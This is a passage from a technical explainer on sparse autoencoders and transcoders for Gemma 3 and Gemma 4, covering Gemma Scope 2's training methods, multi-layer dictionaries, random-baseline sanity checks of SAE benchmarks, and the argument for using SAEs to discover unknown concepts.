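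Google reports no delta loss or FVU on the chat models' replies, so there is no direct evidence yet of how much the new method helped. The earlier results on the refusal direction are a reason for optimism.

The team also fine-tuned a few SAEs on their effect on the language model, using the loss

$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

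where MSE is the reconstruction error and KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The factor $\alpha$ rescales the second term to the size of the first, so $\beta$ alone sets their relative weight. If MSE is 0.2 and KL is 0.05, for example, $\alpha$ is 4 and both terms are 0.2 before $\beta$ applies. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients, since otherwise the KL term would cancel out. The technical paper has no results for these SAEs.

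### Dictionaries that span several layers

Separate SAEs for each layer can learn the same concept many times. A language model may also build up one concept over several layers, so that each layer's SAE captures only part of it. Gemma Scope 2 includes three kinds of model that help with these problems, the simplest of which still works on one layer at a time.

A skip transcoder adds a plain matrix to an ordinary transcoder. If $x$ is the input to an MLP, the predicted output is

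$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

MLPs are nonlinear, but part of what they do is close to linear, such as passing on a direction in rotated form. An ordinary transcoder has to use latents for this part, while a skip transcoder handles it with $W_{\text{skip}}$ and can use its latents for the rest. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that the extra matrix improved the fit to the MLP without lowering interpretability scores on Pythia 160M, a small model. However, nobody has broken $W_{\text{skip}}$ itself into interpretable parts.

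The crosscoders described earlier compared two models. Those in Gemma Scope 2 compare four layers of the same model, reading and reconstructing the residual stream at each of them. Google calls them weakly causal because each latent reads from one layer and can write only to that layer and later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ as the activation at layer $\ell$, the steps are

$$f^{\ell} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{x}^{m} = b_{\text{dec}}^{m} + \sum_{\ell \le m} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to m} f^{\ell}$$

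In the 1B model, a latent that reads from layer 13 can help reconstruct layers 13, 17 and 22 but not layer 7. Without this rule, the crosscoder could reconstruct an early layer's activation using information that the model computes only in later layers. If a concept first appears at layer 13 and persists, one latent can describe it at all three layers, whereas separate SAEs would need three latents.

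A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to the MLPs. Its latents read the input to one MLP and contribute to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{m} = b_{\text{dec}}^{m} + \sum_{\ell \le m} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to m} f^{\ell} \;\big(+\; W_{\text{skip}}^{m}\,x^{m}\big)$$

Here $x^{m}$ is the input to the MLP at layer $m$, and the last term is optional. Suppose several MLPs in a row each strengthen the direction for "Texas". An attribution graph made with ordinary transcoders shows this as a chain of similar latents, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with a single latent.

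### Why the cost grows with the square of the layers

Each pair of layers in these formulas has its own decoder matrix. With $L$ layers, $L$ matrices write to the same layer, $L - 1$ write one layer ahead, and so on, for a total of $L(L+1)/2$. The four-layer crosscoders need 10. A cross-layer transcoder needs 171 for the 270M model and 351 for the 1B model. It would need 1,953 for the 27B model, where each matrix is also far larger. This is presumably why the team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

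The parameters have to fit in memory, so the team divided the decoders among many chips. Computation can grow more slowly because only the active latents contribute to the output. A "sparse kernel", a program that fetches only the decoder vectors of those latents, avoids multiplying by thousands of zeros. Google says that with this method, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

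It is unclear whether the released models were trained with sparse kernels, which the technical paper's introduction presents as the team's solution. According to an appendix, the team used the kernels for experiments with BatchTopK SAEs, found no benefit in extending them to JumpReLU, and released only JumpReLU models. But later in the same appendix, the team reports that it typically trained its multi-layer models with BatchTopK and then converted them to JumpReLU, so those models may have used the kernels.

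To save more compute, the team started the multi-layer models from finished single-layer SAEs. Simply joining the SAEs together produced many duplicates, with latents at different layers for more or less the same concept. The team instead built the starting dictionary in order, from the earliest layer:

1. Take a group of latents from the start of the layer's Matryoshka order, where the more general latents are.
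2. For each one, find the latents in later SAEs that would respond to it most strongly, by comparing its decoder direction with their encoder directions.
3. Cross those later latents off the list, then move on to the next layer.

The resulting model has too many active latents, since it inherits them from several SAEs. The team therefore set the target L0 high at first and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

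In the crosscoder that Google tracked through training, the decoder directions moved away from their starting values but remained fairly similar to them. Google takes this as a sign that the single-layer latents were already close to suitable crosscoder latents. Training may instead have settled on a solution simply because it was near the starting point. A comparison with a crosscoder trained from random weights would help distinguish between these explanations, but the technical paper doesn't include one.

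### How well the new dictionaries work

The technical paper mostly repeats the kinds of evaluation used in 2024 and presents most results as charts. Delta loss is again higher for residual-stream SAEs than for SAEs at the other two sites, while FVU is roughly the same at all three. In the 1B model, SAEs that are wider or have a higher L0 reconstruct better, but neither width nor L0 has a significant effect on automated interpretability scores. For these scores, a language model explains a latent and then uses that explanation to predict which passages the latent fires on. Latents that fire more often score slightly lower.

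Skip connections reduced the FVU of both transcoders and cross-layer transcoders at a given L0. Google also made attribution graphs for the 1B chat model on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the correct continuation is the rest of the abbreviation. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than ordinary transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the answer, and skip connections reduced the number for both kinds.

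Google says its graphs were generally consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding that cross-layer transcoders give sparser graphs, but it shows the detailed comparison for only this prompt. A smaller graph is easier to read, though skip connections move part of the computation from the latents into a matrix that the graph does not break down.

The technical paper has no results on probing, steering or unlearning, and no SAEBench results for the new SAEs. It also doesn't compare Matryoshka training with ordinary training on Gemma 3, or show how much the frequency penalty worsened reconstruction. These omissions are a little surprising given the team's advice to other researchers in March. The team lists comparisons with simple baselines among the work it hopes others will do.

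The new training methods were sensible responses to known faults, and experiments on Gemma 2 provide good support for Matryoshka training. But the SAEs for Gemma 3 may still not beat a linear probe. Reducing absorption could help a probe that relies on a few latents, but it would not help with concepts that are missing from the dictionary.

### Which model to use

Google recommends the residual-stream SAEs at the four selected layers for most purposes, including steering and exploring what a model represents. It suggests using SAEs with 65K or 262K latents and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60. These are wider than the 16K SAEs that many researchers used from the first release. Google may recommend larger dictionaries now because Matryoshka training is meant to keep their general latents intact.

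Medium SAEs exist only at the four layers, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* also notes. Anyone who needs every layer has to choose between "small" (10 to 20) and "large". Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether "large" starts at 60 or 90, but each SAE's configuration file gives the exact value.

The team recommends tracing circuits with the transcoders that have skip connections, at every layer. A width of 262K gives a more detailed graph but can require a great deal of compute on the bigger models, where 16K may be the practical choice.

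The example code on Google's page for the 4B chat model tries to load layer 12 from the folder with the wider choice of settings, but for the 4B model that folder covers only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The example was evidently written for the 270M model, which does have layer 12.

### SAEs for Gemma 4

Google has since released Gemma 4, but it seems to have no official Gemma Scope. In July 2026, DeepMind's Gemma Scope page still listed nothing newer than Gemma 3. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, found no usable SAE for Gemma 4 and trained one from scratch.

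Other people have released SAEs for Gemma 4. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* includes a Matryoshka SAE with 131K latents for layer 30 of the 31B model. Neuronpedia also hosts Matryoshka SAEs with 65K latents for two smaller models, at layer 21 of Gemma 4 E4B and layer 17 of Gemma 4 E2B. Each SAE covers one layer, which is enough to study individual latents but not to follow a computation through the model.

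Two collections cover every layer of E2B, which has 5.1 billion parameters. *gemma-loupe* has 35 TopK SAEs with about 49,000 latents each, along with the passages that activate each latent most. The *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* has JumpReLU SAEs for the chat version. One of these, for layer 8, has a reported average L0 of 1,151. The activation vector has 1,536 entries, so this SAE's description of a token is not much shorter than the activation itself.

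In *60 Layers of Interpretability*, Kruger released TopK SAEs for all 60 layers of the 31B model, with 43,008 latents in each. Two language models independently labelled 50 selected latents per layer. This covers 3,000 of the roughly 2.6 million latents, so users will have to interpret the rest themselves.

Researchers have also started to apply SAEs to Gemma 4's image inputs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 latents at layer 26 of Gemma 4 E2B, on activations for the 280 patches into which the model divides each image. Gemma Scope 2 was trained only on text, although the larger Gemma 3 models also accept images.

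## Do the latents match the model's own concepts? Random baselines and the case for discovery

An SAE's latents might be useful without being the units in which a language model computes, just as a library's subject headings help people find books even though the writers didn't have those headings in mind. Two papers at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 address these questions separately, one on whether the latents are the model's own units and the other on whether they are useful.

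### A test with known features

Artificial data lets researchers check an SAE against features they already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction, with about 20 active at a time. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so every dictionary had the right size and sparsity.

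In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, and nearly all of those were among the most common.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Take 100 independent features at right angles, each with strength 1 when active. Eight appear on one token in 10 and the other 92 on one token in 300. A feature that appears with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance, so the two groups contribute

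$$8 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.72, \qquad 92 \times \tfrac{1}{300} \times \tfrac{299}{300} \approx 0.31$$

An SAE that learned only the eight frequent features would explain 70 per cent of the variance. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, estimated from the range of frequencies they used. Their SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance, and the rest of that presumably came from latents that match no single feature.

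The same three designs did even worse when all features were equally common, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. In that test, BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

An SAE can also reconstruct well with the wrong directions. Suppose two features point east and north, and the SAE has latents pointing north-east, south-east and north-west. It can reproduce east exactly by adding north-east and south-east, each with strength 0.71, and north by adding north-east and north-west at the same strength. When both features are active, the north-east latent alone is enough. The reconstruction is perfect, yet no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature. In a space with 32 times as many features as dimensions, many such alternatives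 exist.

TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the equally common features, so recovery was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think its fixed limit on the number of active latents per token leaves less room for alternative solutions. They found the same ranking on the more structured artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, where the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other three.

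The exact recovery rates may depend a lot on how the SAEs were trained. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the same artificial data, using the benchmark's recommended settings. Their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin paired each latent with one feature instead of finding the closest latent for every feature, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. But none of his JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs failed as badly as those designs did in the simpler experiment.

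### What happens when part of the SAE stays random

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds of SAE that could learn only in part:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's direction is random and never changes. The encoder still learns when to use it.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
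- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern each latent looks for is random and never changes. The decoder and the activation thresholds still learn.

If a benchmark score shows that an SAE has found the model's features, these handicapped versions should score much lower. The team trained all the SAEs itself, on 500 million tokens of web text, and did not test Gemma Scope's own weights. It used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 131,072. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

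| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench. Automated interpretability is measured here as the share of 100 passages classified correctly. The soft-frozen SAE scored about 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90, while guessing would score 0.5.

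Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But those figures use the best baseline for each test: the probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly on editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse on probing. Across all their models and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

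The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $y$ a concept's direction at right angles to it. The latent can move to

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,y$$

which has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $r$ and 0.6 with $y$. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, or 0.02. The latent can therefore point towards the concept almost 30 times as strongly as chance would allow. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of a given feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction, but this doesn't rule out useful partial alignment. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with the concept, and the scores fell only a little, to 0.637 on one-latent probing and 0.681 on editing.

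Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The encoder was still trained in both decoder baselines, so freezing the decoder is also an indirect test of these scores. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test, and only about 30 per cent of the latents in that baseline scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

Even so, the frozen encoder's probing score suggests that a good score on this benchmark is weaker evidence of a dictionary's quality than it seems. The encoder's best single latent reached 0.638, achieving over 60 per cent of the trained SAE's gain over guessing. Among 73,728 random patterns, some will correlate with almost any concept.

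The editing scores at layer 19 and on Llama are even less informative. The test averages two scores, one for whether an edit changes the intended fact and one for whether it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 there and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52, so the near-tie may only mean none of the edits did much.

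### What this means for Gemma Scope

Chanin ran the same benchmark on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65K latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE scored 0.722 on probing with one latent, 0.852 on probing with five, and 0.706 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAEs had nearly the same scores, so the doubts about what such scores prove also apply to Gemma Scope.

Chanin repeated each test five times on this one SAE, changing only the random seed, to see how much the scores vary by chance. When probing with one latent, two SAEs have to differ by about 0.035 before a single run of each can distinguish them, and the frozen decoder's deficit was only 0.029. With five latents, a difference of 0.012 is enough, and the deficit was 0.052. So part of the apparent tie comes from noise in the one-latent test.

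Two other SAEBench tests, targeted probe perturbation and the removal of unwanted associations, did worse in Chanin's audit. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained. On artificial data, an SAE with exactly the right features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs at the removal test's usual setting. The Matryoshka design, which DeepMind adopted for Gemma Scope 2, had done well at removing associations, and these results weaken that argument for it. The evidence that the design reduces absorption is unaffected, because Chanin did not audit the absorption test.

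Probing was more reliable. On artificial data, its scores tended to be higher when the latents were more similar to the true features, although nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 on the easiest version.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap et al. (2026) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, and in many settings got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. A random model has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the text, so a latent can fire reliably on a particular word and get a good label without revealing anything the model learned. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, Karvonen, Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the result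 but thought the labelling method partly explained it.

No direct replication or rebuttal of the frozen-SAE experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of current evaluation and not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it.

Differences between training runs are another reason to doubt that the latents are the model's own units. Chanin cites an experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30 per cent of their latents. If there were one true set of features and SAEs found it, the overlap should be much higher. Individual latents can still correspond to something the model uses. The best evidence for that comes from changing a latent and comparing the effect with that of changing random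 directions, as Ferrando and colleagues did for unknown names. The frozen baselines don't undermine such experiments.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs can be valuable despite the comparisons they have lost. In probing, steering and unlearning, researchers start with a concept, whereas in discovery they start with a question and look for the concept that answers it. That concept may already be familiar. For instance, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

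Their main example is a collection of news headlines with a measure of how much readers engaged with each one. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method in three steps:

1. A language model turns each headline into an embedding, a single vector for the whole text, and an SAE turns the embedding into a few active latents.
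2. A statistical method such as the lasso, which keeps only a few predictors, picks the latents that best predict engagement.
3. A language model compares headlines on which a chosen latent fires strongly with headlines on which it doesn't fire, and describes the difference.

The description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases. It also did better than selecting entries of the embedding without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. They don't give the size of any of these differences.

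A latent can be unreliable and still be useful for generating hypotheses. Suppose a latent misses a third of the headlines about protests. That makes it a poor detector, but its description can still prompt someone to look at protests. A person or a language model can then label all the headlines for protests and check the relationship without the SAE.

But the check needs new data. If a researcher tests 16,384 latents for a link with engagement at the usual 5 per cent level, about 819 will pass by chance even if none has a real link. A concept may also stand in for something else, such as the newspaper section where protest stories appear. The 2026 paper on conditional hypotheses therefore includes such factors when selecting latents.

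Researchers have used similar methods to find differences between models and oddities in training data. Peng and colleagues cite one study that used latents to find that the larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. They cite another that used latents to find that human raters often preferred toxic responses in data used to train chat models.

### Does the distinction explain the failures?

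Peng and colleagues give two familiar reasons why SAEs lose to other methods on known concepts: SAEs discard information that a probe could use, and chat models respond well to prompting.

But the distinction doesn't fit every result. Regular expressions are a known concept, yet SAEs blocked them better than the alternatives tested. Steering also improved considerably when Jørgensen and Hansen used better labels, so some of the earlier failure came from the labels rather than the kind of task. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may become competitive on known concepts.

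Marks is interested in cases where researchers know what worries them but have no data that isolates it. These cases fall between the two categories, and Peng and colleagues' argument doesn't settle whether SAEs help with them.

Their second main example of discovery depends on whether the latents match the model's own concepts, which is the question the random baselines raised. Anthropic researchers used sparse methods slightly different from SAEs to study a model that completed a rhyme. The first line ended in "grab it", and the second in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme. This is a claim about the model's own computation, so a good hypothesis from the latents wasn't enough, and the researchers had to change the model's activations to confirm it. The headline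 example doesn't depend on whether any language model thinks in terms of protests, because its claim is only about how readers respond to them.

### Would simpler methods find the same things?

A language model could read some headlines and suggest what makes people click. If it reads 100 out of 100,000, and a concept that matters appears in 1 per cent of all the headlines, it will see that concept about once, while an SAE latent for it would have about 1,000 examples. The SAE's advantage shrinks if the language model can read many more headlines, or if it proposes hundreds of concepts and then labels the whole collection for each. Peng and colleagues' comparison, which favoured SAEs, dates from 2025, and language models have improved a lot since. DeepMind's simple agents for finding differences between two models are one sign that SAEs aren't always necessary for discovery.

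Clustering has a different weakness because it usually groups texts by whatever distinguishes them most, often their subject. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses latents to choose the basis for grouping. A researcher who wants to group reviews by sentiment supplies a few phrases, such as "positive" and "negative". The method keeps the latents whose labels are closest to those phrases, for example the nearest 100, and clusters the texts using only those latents. The researcher has to choose the property to group by but doesn't need to know the resulting groups in advance.

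*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) concludes that SAEs may also be able to detect concepts that were missing from their training data. It left pictures of tench, a kind of fish, out of an SAE's training set and then looked for latents that could identify them. It suggests that an unusually bad score on one concept could be a sign of something new.

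*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (September 2026) gives mixed evidence on a related task, which is detecting safety problems from unusual activations without labelled examples. A large share of the improvement over one existing method came from applying it to SAE latents instead of raw activations. But on Gemma 4 26B, the best method using latents had an AUROC of 0.904, against 0.901 for Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from the average. On Qwen3 8B and GPT-oss 20B, a standard statistical model of which activations are common did slightly better, at 0.942 and 0.925. Detecting unusual activations is also only part of discovery, because it doesn't identify the concepts behind them.

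The frozen SAEs would make a useful control for Peng and colleagues' method. Choosing latents that predict engagement is similar to sparse probing, and describing them is similar to automated interpretability. These partly random SAEs did fairly well on both tasks, so they might also generate good hypotheses. If they did, the hypotheses could still be correct, but much of the benefit would come from many candidate patterns and a language model to name them, and less from learning the right dictionary.

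Nobody seems to have published that comparison, or a test of discovery methods on Gemma Scope 2. A fair comparison would give a trained SAE, a frozen one, a clustering method and a language model the same texts and budget, then count how many of their hypotheses hold up on new data.
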